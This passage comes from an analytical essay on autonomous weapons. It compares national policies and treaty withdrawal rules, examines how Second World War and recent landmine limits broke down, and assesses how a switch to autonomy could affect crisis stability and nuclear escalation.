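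The dispute is only a partial test, though, because the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon. The software that lets a cheap drone recognise a tank is far smaller than such models, and many companies and army units can make it. A refusal by a large AI company could limit the planning software behind a drone force, but the drones could still pick out targets. Contracts also need definitions, and Just Security describes disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means as a serious gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons.

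### Rules in other countries

Ukraine officially says it fields no weapon that can choose and attack targets without a person, but it has tested such AI in occupied Crimea. It has published no procedure like the American one, which names the responsible officials and defines a waiver. A change in policy might therefore need only an order from the defence ministry or the high command, and outsiders would have no published text to compare it with.

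The British government has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. Its 2022 policy on AI in defence calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The policy accepts that people may exercise control by setting the limits within which a weapon operates, so a person does not always have to watch each attack. A swarm set to attack armoured vehicles in one valley for one hour might meet this standard. Britain could therefore switch on a good deal of autonomy without breaking its stated policy, by arguing that the context had changed.

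China told a UN meeting in Geneva in 2018 that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. Its position paper that year defined these weapons very narrowly. Among other criteria, a weapon had to be able to learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expected, and it had to be impossible to stop once started, so almost any drone with an off switch would fall outside the definition. China's rules for its own commanders are not public.

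Russia has argued at the same talks that existing law is enough and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. That position commits it to little, so if Ukrainian experts are right that software chose the target in Zaporizhzhia, Russia switched from remotely piloted drones to autonomous ones without having to give up a public commitment.

Comparing the texts of national rules is misleading because some are much more detailed than others. The American rules look permissive partly because they are detailed enough for readers to find the exceptions. A rival can learn from them which officials would have to act and roughly which steps they would follow. It can learn almost nothing from China's and Russia's statements about who could order autonomy switched on, so it has to assume that someone could do it with a message.

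By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed a US declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, according to the Congressional Research Service. The declaration is not legally binding, so a government can stop following it without notifying anyone.

### Withdrawing from a treaty

Treaties bind states more firmly than national rules do, but most weapons treaties set out how a state can withdraw. No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though states have discussed one since 2014. The withdrawal terms in existing treaties show what a future one might allow.

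| Treaty | Notice required | If the state is at war when the notice runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months, with reasons | The withdrawal takes effect |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months, with reasons | The withdrawal takes effect |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days, with reasons | The withdrawal takes effect |
| First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) | One year | The treaty binds the state until the war ends |
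| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (1980) | One year | The treaty binds the state until the war ends |
| Landmine treaty (1997) | Six months | The treaty binds the state until the war ends |
| Cluster munitions treaty (2008) | Six months | The treaty binds the state until the war ends |

A state leaving one of the treaties in the first three rows has to explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and an invasion would clearly qualify. Under the other treaties, a state that is at war when its notice period ends stays bound until the war is over, even though that is when it would most like to leave. A government that gave six months' notice in January would be bound throughout a war that began in May, but would already be free if war began in August.

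Under the landmine treaty, a state's withdrawal cannot take effect while that state is at war, so a government that fears war has a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Five of Russia's neighbours left this way after giving notice in 2025. A notice of withdrawal is public and gives rivals months to respond, while a change of software can go unseen. A ban on autonomous weapons with the same clause would make part of the switch to autonomy visible, at least for governments that obeyed the treaty.

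States have held talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. A new protocol to that convention would carry its withdrawal rule, under which a state must give a year's notice and cannot leave during a war.

### Suspension and reprisal

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to suspend a treaty without leaving it if the treaty provides for this or all the parties agree. Under draft articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2011, war does not by itself end or suspend a treaty, and treaties on the law of armed conflict are presumed to stay in force. Ukraine nevertheless told the UN in 2025 that it was suspending the landmine treaty, which has no suspension clause.

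The Vienna Convention also lets a state suspend a treaty between itself and a party that has seriously breached it, if the breach specially affects that state. If an adversary switched on autonomy in breach of a treaty, a state could use this rule to justify doing the same. But the convention makes an exception for rules that protect people in humanitarian treaties, which a state must keep even when its enemy does not. Whether a ban on autonomous weapons fell under that exception would depend on its wording. A rule against weapons that select people as targets would probably qualify because it looks like a protection of people. A cap on the number of autonomous drones looks more like ordinary arms control, so a state could probably suspend it after an enemy's breach.

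States can also attach conditions when they join a treaty. Many parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits using chemical and biological weapons in war, joined on the condition that it would no longer bind them towards an enemy that broke it. For those states, the ban was in effect a promise not to use the weapons first. The Chemical Weapons Convention later ruled out such conditions for chemical weapons by prohibiting their use "under any circumstances" and forbidding reservations to its articles.

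When Britain joined the First Additional Protocol in 1998, it stated that if an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or other protected targets, Britain would consider itself entitled to respond with measures that the protocol otherwise forbids. Under the statement, it could do so only to make the enemy stop, and only after the enemy had ignored a formal warning and the decision had been made at the highest level of government.

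A promise that binds a state only while its enemy complies works best when violations are easy to see. Gas causes recognisable injuries, and bombing a hospital leaves ruins. A state that had promised to keep people in control of its drones unless its enemy stopped doing so would have to judge from radio silence, wrecks and odd flight paths whether the promise still applied. Its government could wrongly conclude in good faith that it was free to switch on autonomy, or could invent a violation that nobody was able to disprove.

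## Earlier weapons limits at the outbreak of war

Germany was loosening the rules for its submarines 18 days after Britain entered the Second World War on September 3, 1939. But neither country used poison gas against the other's forces in more than five years of fighting, and a loose understanding that they would not bomb each other's cities lasted about a year. All three limits covered weapons that armed forces already owned, as do limits on autonomy already built into weapons, so a government could lift them with an order. A more recent case is the treaty banning landmines, which five states near Russia have left and Ukraine says it has suspended.

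### Submarines and merchant ships

Under the old rules of naval war, a warship had to stop an enemy merchant ship and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. Submarines struggle to do this because they depend on hiding and are easy to ram or shell on the surface. The main naval powers nevertheless applied the rule to submarines in 1930 and reaffirmed it in the London Protocol of November 1936, which Germany joined before the war. According to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), the protocol has 53 parties and allowed exceptions only for ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats did not normally count as a place of safety.

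Britain depended on imported food and fuel, so Germany had much to gain from sinking merchant ships quickly. British precautions also made the rule more dangerous to obey, because a U-boat that surfaced to give a warning risked being shelled or rammed. A 1938 Admiralty handbook told merchant captains to report submarines, as Theatrum Belli's *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl* notes. Once the war began, the Admiralty armed many merchant ships, and on October 1, 1939 it announced that it had ordered them to ram U-boats if possible.

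Germany abandoned the rule in stages. The table is based on the Nuremberg tribunal's judgment on Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, as reprinted by the history website TracesOfWar.

| Date | What U-boats could now attack without warning | Days since Britain entered the war |
|---|---|---|
| September 21, 1939 | Any ship, even a neutral one, sailing at night without lights in the English Channel | 18 |
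| October 17, 1939 | All enemy merchant ships | 44 |
| January 1, 1940 | Greek ships around the British Isles, and ships of any nationality in part of the Bristol Channel | 120 |
| January 6, 1940 | All ships in a defined part of the North Sea | 125 |
| January 18, 1940 | Ships near enemy coasts, wherever Germany could pretend that they had hit a mine | 137 |

The last order exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships. Germany observed the limit longest toward countries it did not want to provoke, and broke it most freely where it could hide the violations.

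The prosecution at Nuremberg said Germany had ignored the protocol from the first day. Dönitz said he had only responded to what British merchant ships were doing. The judges did not hold him guilty for attacking armed British merchant ships, but they found that sinking neutral ships in declared zones and ordering crews not to rescue survivors broke the protocol. They did not base his sentence on these breaches, partly because Britain had announced on May 8, 1940 that it would sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. That announcement came eight months into the war and at first covered only this strait. Britain had less to gain from such attacks because Germany depended far less on shipping than Britain did.

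The United States moved much faster. About four and a half hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor began, the Navy ordered its forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". The United States was a party to the 1936 protocol, and Japan had not yet begun a comparable campaign against American merchant ships. StrategyPage's *Execute against Japan*, a review of naval officer Joel Holwitt's book, says Holwitt demolishes the common view that Pearl Harbor alone caused the decision.

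Another review of that book, *Execute Against Japan* (Wisecup and Holwitt, 2010), describes the preparations. In March 1941 Admiral Edward Kalbfus recommended unrestricted warfare against Japan, but the Navy's General Board rejected the idea. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, kept the memo and later passed it to the commander of the Asiatic Fleet. Stark knew that the State Department would never agree, so he decided not to raise the matter until the United States was at war. An officer carried the message to the Philippines and explained it in person. No surviving document seems to show that the country's civilian leaders took part in the decision.

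This is the closest historical case to a wartime switch to autonomy. The weapons were in service, a public commitment restricted their use, and a few officers had quietly decided what would happen when war came. American treaties in November 1941 therefore gave rivals no useful indication of how the United States would fight in December.

But American crews were not ready for the new policy. Their commanders had trained under the protocol's rule and feared that other countries would treat them as pirates if they sank merchant ships without warning, so they had practised attacking fast warships. The Navy developed most of its tactics for attacking merchant ships during the war. Unreliable torpedoes also hampered crews until 1943. An armed force that keeps an autonomous mode switched off might need months of combat to use it well, unless it trained with the mode in peacetime.

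Germany probably loosened its rules more slowly than the United States partly because of neutral countries. Germany went area by area because it wanted to keep the United States out of the war, while the United States had no comparably powerful neutral to consider in the Pacific. A state that relies on cautious allies might also loosen its limits on autonomy area by area, starting at sea or along an empty stretch of front.

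### Bombing of cities

No treaty in force in 1939 dealt specifically with bombing cities from aircraft. Jurists drafted rules for air warfare in 1923, but governments never adopted them. On September 1, 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the countries at war to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided their enemies did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed. German aircraft were already bombing Polish towns the day Roosevelt made his appeal, and on September 25 they bombed Warsaw heavily.

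Britain could have treated the promise as void, but its government feared a much heavier German reply and wanted time to build up its air force. Its bombers attacked German warships and dropped leaflets over German cities, and restraint between the two countries continued even after the destruction of the capital of a British ally.

Britain's restraint in bombing Germany gave way after just over eight months, under the pressure of the German offensive in western Europe. On May 10, 1940, German aircraft bombed the German city of Freiburg by mistake, killing 57 people, and the German government blamed the Allies. Four days later German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed more than 800. On May 15 the British cabinet allowed attacks east of the Rhine, and that night about 100 bombers set out for oil and railway targets in the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland.

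Bomber crews flying at night could seldom find a particular factory, so many bombs fell on houses. On August 24, 1940, German bombers hit central London, probably through a navigation error. The Royal Air Force (RAF) raided Berlin the next night, and on September 7 Germany began its sustained bombing of London. In December the RAF deliberately aimed at the centre of Mannheim. By the end of the war, bombing had killed around 600,000 civilians in Europe, according to the historian Richard Overy.

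It is hard to say who broke this limit. Germany bombed cities first, in Poland. Britain was the first of the two to bomb the other's interior on a large scale, and Germany was the first to wage a long bombing campaign against the other's capital. Each government could describe its latest step as a small extension of the last one or as a reply to the enemy. The limit set no clear boundary between bombing a dockyard, a railway yard in a city and the city itself.

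### Poison gas

Britain, France and Germany all held stocks of gas at the start of the Second World War, and each said it would observe the Geneva Protocol's ban on using it if its enemies did.

Britain faced real pressure to use gas. In 1940 it planned to spray German troops with mustard gas if they landed on its beaches. In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study the use of gas against Germany, and they advised against it. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a history by Marion Girard Dorsey, describes chemical weapons as never far below the surface of Western strategy. Enemy use of gas was always going to be the trigger for Allied use, and the enemy knew that the Allies had gas.

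Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China. Neither victim could retaliate with gas. Germany murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers and gas vans. Restraint in the use of gas protected only soldiers and cities whose governments could retaliate. This is strong evidence that fear of retaliation mattered more than moral revulsion, although revulsion may have helped make gas unpopular with armies.

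Mistaken beliefs also encouraged restraint. Germany had produced nerve agents that the Allies had not developed, but German experts suspected that the Allies had them too. Uncertainty about an enemy's weapons can therefore make a government more cautious, though it may also frighten one into acting early.

In December 1943, German bombers attacking the Italian port of Bari sank an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs. The gas killed dozens of servicemen as well as civilians. The accident could have ended the restraint on gas warfare, but neither side began using gas as a result.

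### Legro's comparison

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared these three limits in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), a book about Britain and Germany. One familiar explanation is that international norms determine what states do, in which case the strongest rules should survive longest. Another is that the balance of power does, in which case a state should break a limit when doing so gives it an advantage over its enemy. Legro argues that the organisational culture of the armed forces, meaning their beliefs and habits about how to fight, mattered more than either because it shaped what each government wanted.

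| | Written rule | Who stood to gain from breaking it | Military culture | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Exact, with dozens of parties | Germany, since Britain lived on imports | The U-boat arm wanted to attack trade; the British navy put battleships first | Germany broke it within weeks |
| City bombing | Only conditional promises | Probably Germany in 1940, with its larger air force | The RAF had planned for years to bomb the enemy's homeland; the German air force mainly supported the army | Britain widened the bombing in May 1940 |
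| Gas | A clear ban, with a right of reply | Different sides at different times | Both armies found gas awkward and preferred other weapons | Neither side used it against the other |

Norms alone do not explain these outcomes well. The submarine rule was the most detailed of the three and broke first, while the promises about cities lasted months longer even though no treaty backed them. The balance of power explains Germany's use of submarines, but it does not easily explain why Britain widened the air war when its own air force was weaker.

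Legro's theory also holds that armed forces seize on accidents that suit the war they already want to fight, according to Wikisum's *Military culture and inadvertent escalation in World War II*, a set of student notes on his 1994 article. Consistent with this, a stray raid on London in August 1940 helped set off a bombing campaign that both air forces could carry out, whereas a cloud of mustard gas in the crowded port of Bari in 1943 led to no escalation.

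Fear of retaliation can also explain the restraint on gas, without any reference to culture, and it explains why Italy and Japan used gas on enemies who had none. Individual leaders may have mattered too, since gas had injured Hitler in the First World War. Culture is also hard to separate from geography, because an island that depends on seaborne trade will naturally build a navy to protect it. Three cases are too few to settle which explanation is right.

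The American order of December 1941 does not easily fit a simple version of Legro's argument. The submarine force had trained for years to fight warships and obey the rule, yet it changed within hours because a few senior officers had decided it should. Their beliefs may have mattered more than the crews' habits.

If Legro is right, the habits of the people who fly and command a government's weapons may be a better guide to its wartime choices than its published policy on autonomy. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 exposed a difference in habits between the Army, which ran the batteries, and the Air Force, which flew many of the aircraft at risk. An organisation built around autonomous weapons, such as the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, may be quicker to switch on autonomy after a lost link or an enemy strike, while one built around skilled pilots may first look for better radios.

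### Landmines since 2025

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Its members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer them "under any circumstances". By 2026, 94 countries had destroyed their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Russia, China and the United States never joined.

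After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several of Russia's neighbours decided they might need antipersonnel mines again. In March 2025 ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's prime minister did the same in April. The Baltic states gave notice on June 27, Finland on July 10 and Poland on August 20, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on February 20, 2026.

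The governments gave the same basic reason, that Russia had become a greater military threat. UN News (2025) reports that they cited dramatically changed security conditions since 2022. They gave up the limit in peacetime so that their armies could buy mines and train with them before any invasion. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign against the weapons, criticizes five states for renouncing their obligations "in a matter of months".

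Protest did little to slow the countries leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. At least 22 member states and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern, according to Human Rights Watch, and about 80,000 Europeans signed a petition. Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines again (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). By October 2026, Finland was planning to acquire a million of them (Overton 2026, *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*). That month, Estonia's parliament lifted its ban on transporting the mines across the country, the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform reported.

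Norway, however, also borders Russia and has stayed in the convention. The treaty had 162 members in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), down from 166 before five states left and Lebanon joined. The withdrawals by frightened states have not so far led to a wider collapse.

Ukraine, which could not leave the mine ban treaty during a war, announced on July 21, 2025, that it was suspending the treaty until the fighting ended. Its foreign ministry said that Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", according to Global Rift. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) reports that, according to military analysts, leaving the treaty could help slow Russian advances. The other members rejected the suspension at their meeting that December.

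Ukraine seems to have stopped observing its limit on anti-personnel mines within the first year of the full-scale war, about three years before the government said so. Landmine Monitor's researchers have reported new Ukrainian use since 2022. According to UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), they accused Ukraine at the launch of their 2025 report of using mines and acquiring stocks from the United States, which had announced in November 2024 that it would send Ukraine anti-personnel mines. UN News mentions signs that drones had dropped some of the mines.

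The United States also loosened its own rules on landmines. In a memo of December 2, 2025, Hegseth cancelled a Biden-era policy that restricted where American forces could use them, according to Abramson. Regional commanders may now decide when and where to use "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a set time. The Washington Post reported the memo on December 19.

### Which features separated the limits

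Four features might explain why the limit on gas held while the others broke. A limit may have a clear threshold, so that everyone can tell when a state crosses it. Others may be able to see a violation. The state may fear its enemy's reply. The weapon may have little military value, so that a state gives up little by not using it. In the table, 2 means the feature strongly favoured restraint, 1 that it was mixed, and 0 that it helped little or not at all. The last column scores limits on latent autonomy as they stand in late 2026.

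| Feature | Submarines | City bombing | Gas | Landmines | Latent autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear threshold | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Visible violation | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fear of reply | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Low military value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The scores are rough judgements, and knowing how the war ended makes it easy to score gas highly. Comparing individual cases is more informative than comparing totals.

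A clear threshold was not enough to save a limit. Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* that "no gas" is a simple rule that enemies can settle on without talking, while "some gas" raises question after question about how much and where. Yet the landmine ban is just as simple, and frightened states left it anyway. For autonomous weapons, the line between a person and software choosing the target seems clear, but it blurs when a person approves a whole area in advance or when the weapons attack scattered groups of targets. Autonomy therefore scores 1.

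The visibility of bombing did not protect cities either. The ruins of Rotterdam were plain to see, and they made further bombing easier to justify. Visibility helps protect a limit only when governments want to avoid retaliation, but secrecy makes breaking a limit more tempting, as Germany's order to pass off U-boat attacks as mine strikes showed. Switching on autonomy scores 0 for visibility because an enemy may need days or weeks to notice it.

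Fear of retaliation is the feature with the best evidence. Britain and Germany did not use poison gas against each other, but it was used in Ethiopia and China, which had little means to respond in kind. Russia was already using landmines, so its neighbours had no new retaliation to fear when they left the treaty banning them. Autonomy scores 1 on this feature between states that both have it in reserve, because each would be worse off if the other switched it on. Against an enemy without the software, it would score 0. Fear of retaliation is also weaker if the enemy is unlikely to detect that autonomy has been switched on.

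Limits on autonomy are most likely to weaken over time as autonomy becomes more useful militarily. Germany hoped to starve Britain through submarine warfare, and Finland sees landmines as a cheaper way to defend a border more than 1,300 km long. Gas was much less useful against troops with masks, and it would have slowed the attacker too. Targeting software is still unreliable, so most armies lose little today by limiting its use. An army whose control links kept failing, and whose software had become as good as its pilots, would be closer to the position of the German navy in 1939, with more to gain from dropping the limits.

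## Effects on crisis stability

Britain and Germany dropped their limits on bombing and submarines after war had begun. Limits on autonomy could cause trouble before a war, because a government that expects its rival to lift them once fighting starts may act on that expectation while both are still trying to avoid one. No two states have yet faced each other in a crisis with large forces that could switch to autonomy, so most writing about the danger is conjecture, and the few experiments are small.

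### Operator links as opening targets

A state facing a large force of remotely operated drones would want to cut their links first. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, expects a well-armed enemy to attack American command networks early in a war, and lists antisatellite weapons, cyberattacks and cuts to undersea cables among the threats. The drones' owner, in turn, would want to destroy the enemy's jammers before they are switched on. Satellites and jammers matter most in the first hours, before either side has adapted. Destroying them may also kill few people, so a government could underestimate how seriously its rival would take the attack.

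Both sides can foresee that an attack on communications links would lead to the use of autonomous modes. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to help defend the island because communications would be impossible there. A Chinese planner who reads this will expect the United States to switch on its weapons' autonomy if its links are attacked, and so has a reason to get China's own autonomous modes ready first.

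A government can also mistake an ordinary loss of a satellite link for an attack. Suppose that on each day of a crisis there is a 1% chance that the enemy opens a war by cutting the link, and a 2% chance that the link fails for another reason, such as a fault or routine harassment. By Bayes' rule, a government that loses the link should put the chance of an attack at about 34%. If it assumes that an attacker would also have switched on autonomy, this probability is far above the 1/7 threshold for switching in the switching game. Waiting for the link to come back would identify many of the roughly two in three cases where there was no attack, but a government that fears a fast attack will not want to wait.

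Commanders also have a reason to order the switch to autonomy early, because the order may not get through once communication links fail. For example, they might switch underwater drones before a long patrol. A standing order that takes effect when a link fails removes this pressure to act early, but a technical fault could then start autonomous attacks without anyone deciding on them.

The Soviet Union faced a similar problem with its nuclear forces. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a Cold War system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone had turned it on, it monitored radiation, tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether the link to the leadership still worked, and if not, it passed authority to launch to an official in a bunker. Accounts differ on the details, but in this one a lost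 link alone did not transfer launch authority, and a person still made the decision. A drone that searches for targets whenever it loses contact with its pilot has neither safeguard. Designers could add a second condition, for example that the drone's own sensors have detected weapons fire.

Leys illustrates the danger of early orders with an invented crisis between the United States and China, one of five scenarios in the article. An American combat drone takes a Chinese air defence radar for a threat and fires first. The clash destroys both machines, along with the logs that might have explained it. Before the two sides wreck each other's satellites, the United States sends a few autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they meet. The two sides agree to a ceasefire two weeks later, but a submersible that has not received word of it sinks a cruiser. American officials have to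 admit that they cannot recall the others, which means they cannot credibly promise to stop fighting, and China breaks off the talks.

### Machine speed and the flash crash

During the Cold War, early-warning systems repeatedly gave false warnings of nuclear attack. Altmann and Sauer cite ordinary causes such as sunlight reflected off clouds and training tapes loaded by mistake. People caught these errors partly because they had time, since a ballistic missile takes 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber several hours. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly reported a warning of American missiles as a malfunction.

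Rival swarms close together would leave no time for such a pause. According to Altmann and Sauer, a glint of sun that software misidentified as a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a simple malfunction could trigger an attack. Rivals do not share their software, so nobody could test beforehand how the swarms would interact.

Even a very low error rate adds up. Suppose 200 pairs of opposing drones patrol near each other, and each pair has a 1 in 100,000 chance per hour of a false alarm that leads to a shot. Over a ten-day crisis, the chance of at least one such shot is 38%.

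The danger then depends on how many further shots each shot provokes. If the average is 0.5, a mistaken shot leads to an average of two shots in all, including the first, and the exchange dies out. At 0.9 it leads to ten. Above 1 the exchange can grow until the weapons run out. At 1.5, with one second between shot and reply, about 58 drones would be firing ten seconds after the first shot. Human crews can keep the average down by hesitating and asking what happened.

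Altmann and Sauer compare such an exchange with the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when high-speed trading programs played an essential part in a collapse of American share prices. Leys draws the same parallel, describing programs that lock one another into selling faster than people can follow. Circuit breakers, rules that automatically suspend trading, stopped the fall. A Chicago futures exchange halted one contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

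An exchange can pause trading for everyone, but Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority can impose a pause on states. Military losses such as a sunk ship also can't be reversed the way the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. And because trading programs interact every working day, their makers can learn from small crashes, while rival swarms might interact for the first time in a crisis.

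However, the comparison with financial trading exaggerates the danger in some respects. Traders everywhere react to the same prices at once, whereas a drone over one strait cannot see a drone over another. An exchange of fire would probably stay local unless a shared network alerted drones elsewhere. Swarms also run out of ammunition, which would limit how long they could keep firing.

A state can also install a circuit breaker on its own side, such as a rule that a swarm may return only so many shots before an operator has to approve more. An exchange grows only if the average number of shots one side fires in reply to each incoming shot, multiplied by the other side's average, is more than 1. If one side answers each shot with 1.5 and the other with 0.5, the product is 0.75 and the exchange dies out. Restraint by one side can therefore be enough to stop escalation. But that side would lose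 more drones, and its government would have to accept those losses in advance, at a time when it trusted its rival least.

The flash crash is therefore a better reason to fear sudden skirmishes than sudden wars. After a skirmish, leaders would still decide whether to keep fighting, although they might not know who had started it. The weapons could make it harder for them to manage the crisis. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, Laird (2020) worries that software built to exploit every opening would treat an enemy's pause, which might be an offer to talk, as a chance to attack. It might also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to strike. Laird expects the fear of a sudden, crippling blow from such weapons to push governments to strike first, before any skirmish.

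### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Laird also describes how a conventional war could turn nuclear. In a hypothetical war in the Baltics around 2030, NATO is trying to expel a Russian invasion force and sends autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO considers this an ordinary part of a conventional campaign. But Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow might see the strikes as the start of an attempt to disarm it and consider using nuclear weapons while it still could. Laird takes this reasoning from Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist who has studied how conventional attacks can threaten an enemy's nuclear forces.

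Swarms might also threaten the nuclear weapons directly. Altmann and Sauer suggest that small drones could damage launchers, antennas, sensors and air intakes, and that autonomous vehicles could put missile submarines at risk. They accept that an attacker might have little confidence that it could disarm its enemy this way, but think the mere possibility would make nuclear powers more nervous.

Horowitz doubts that AI will make such an attack workable soon. An attacker would have to track all of a large country's mobile launchers at once, pass on their positions and hit them before they moved. If a sensor spotted a launcher driving at 40 km/h and a drone as fast as a Shahed set out from 100 km away, the launcher could be about 22 km from where it was spotted by the time the drone arrived. A drone already circling 3 km away would need only a minute, in which the launcher would cover about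 650 m. Autonomous drones could in principle wait nearby without a communications link, but they would have to stay unnoticed deep inside the enemy's territory for as long as the crisis lasted. Horowitz also thinks that weak batteries, poor underwater communications and the number of sensors an attacker would need still protect submarines.

Most of the danger to crisis stability exists without a switch to autonomy, since a piloted drone can also hit a Russian early-warning radar. The switch would make the danger worse in two ways. First, if software chose the radar as a target, Moscow could not tell whether a leader had ordered the attack, and might not believe a denial. Second, a satellite that carries drones' video and commands may also carry messages to nuclear forces. A government that destroyed it to stop the drones might seem to be cutting off its enemy's nuclear forces before a nuclear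 strike.

The speed of fighting may also affect crisis stability. Horowitz describes the worry that leaders who expect to lose a conventional war within hours will loosen their control over nuclear weapons in advance, for example by planning to launch as soon as they get a warning. But he notes that nuclear war plans already allow for a rapid conventional defeat, and that leaders want to keep control over nuclear use.

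### The stabilizing case

Latent autonomy could also make a crisis safer, because an enemy gains less by attacking links if the drones can fight without them. The table shows what an enemy would gain by cutting the share of surviving links from 70% to 20%, using the numbers from the earlier jamming example, in which a linked pilot hits 60% of the time.

| Drone force | Hits per drone, 70% of links surviving | Hits per drone, 20% surviving | Lost to the attack |
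|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots only | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Software takes over when a link fails | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| The same, with software as good as a linked pilot | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

With today's weak software, switching to autonomy when the links are cut removes only a third of what the enemy gains by cutting them. If the software were as good as a pilot, cutting the links would achieve nothing, and the enemy would no longer have reason to risk war by attacking a satellite. The danger may be greatest in between, when a state is known to be improving its software and its rival can see that attacks on that state's links will soon stop working.

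Governments may also find it easier to accept losing a machine than losing a crew. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) uses the contrast to argue that lost drones provoke less anger and create less need to retaliate. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that "we had nobody in the drone".

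Lin-Greenberg tested the idea by running the same wargame several times with different national security practitioners. Every team had to respond to the shootdown of an American aircraft, but some were told it was a drone and others that it carried a crew. *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (Military Times, 2019) describes a 2017 round with 28 participants in seven teams, three of which had lost a plane with four people on board. Teams that lost a drone escalated less, and a survey experiment with military officers supported the result. This is some of the better evidence for the stabilizing case because the scenarios differed in only one respect. But there were few teams, and the games involved the loss of a remotely piloted drone, so they did not test how a government would react if an autonomous drone killed its sailors.

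Governments may also be tempted into more confrontations when they can lose aircraft without losing crews. Lin-Greenberg, in *Game of Drones*, expects drones to make disputes more frequent but less intense. Leys reaches a similar view from a scenario in which an American autonomous drone rams a Chinese one to protect a crewed fighter, and both governments respond by sending more uncrewed patrols. He also imagines a president who enforces a red line in the Middle East because autonomous aircraft can do it without risking pilots. If drones tripled the number of shootdowns, each would have to be a third as likely to escalate to keep the overall risk the same.

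An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, argues that this temptation makes drones escalatory. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria and then bombed the drone's base. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel struck air defences and military positions near Damascus before Russia intervened to calm the exchange. The essay also cites the 2019 shootdown, after which Trump ordered a strike on Iran, cancelled it less than an hour before it was due and turned to cyberattacks. These cases are weaker evidence than the essay claims, because Israel's wider strikes followed the loss of a crewed jet and Trump's restraint fits Lin-Greenberg's theory. But they do show that losing or shooting down a drone does not guarantee calm.

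Autonomy might also give leaders an excuse not to escalate. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet with politicians on board, and Russia blames its autonomous targeting software. Nobody can check the claim, but the United States can use it to resist Turkish demands for military action. The excuse would probably become less convincing with repeated use. A state could also call a planned attack a malfunction, and the victim might retaliate anyway to protect its own reputation.

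A state that can switch quickly has less need to switch early, as the switching game suggested for slow fronts. Horowitz argues similarly that the more confident a state is that its nuclear forces could survive an attack and strike back, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. He thinks this may be why senior American officials have been unenthusiastic about using AI for core nuclear tasks, while Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and submarines. By the same reasoning, North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted to automate. Horowitz says there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim, and he expects the risk to be highest early on, when people trust new systems too much.

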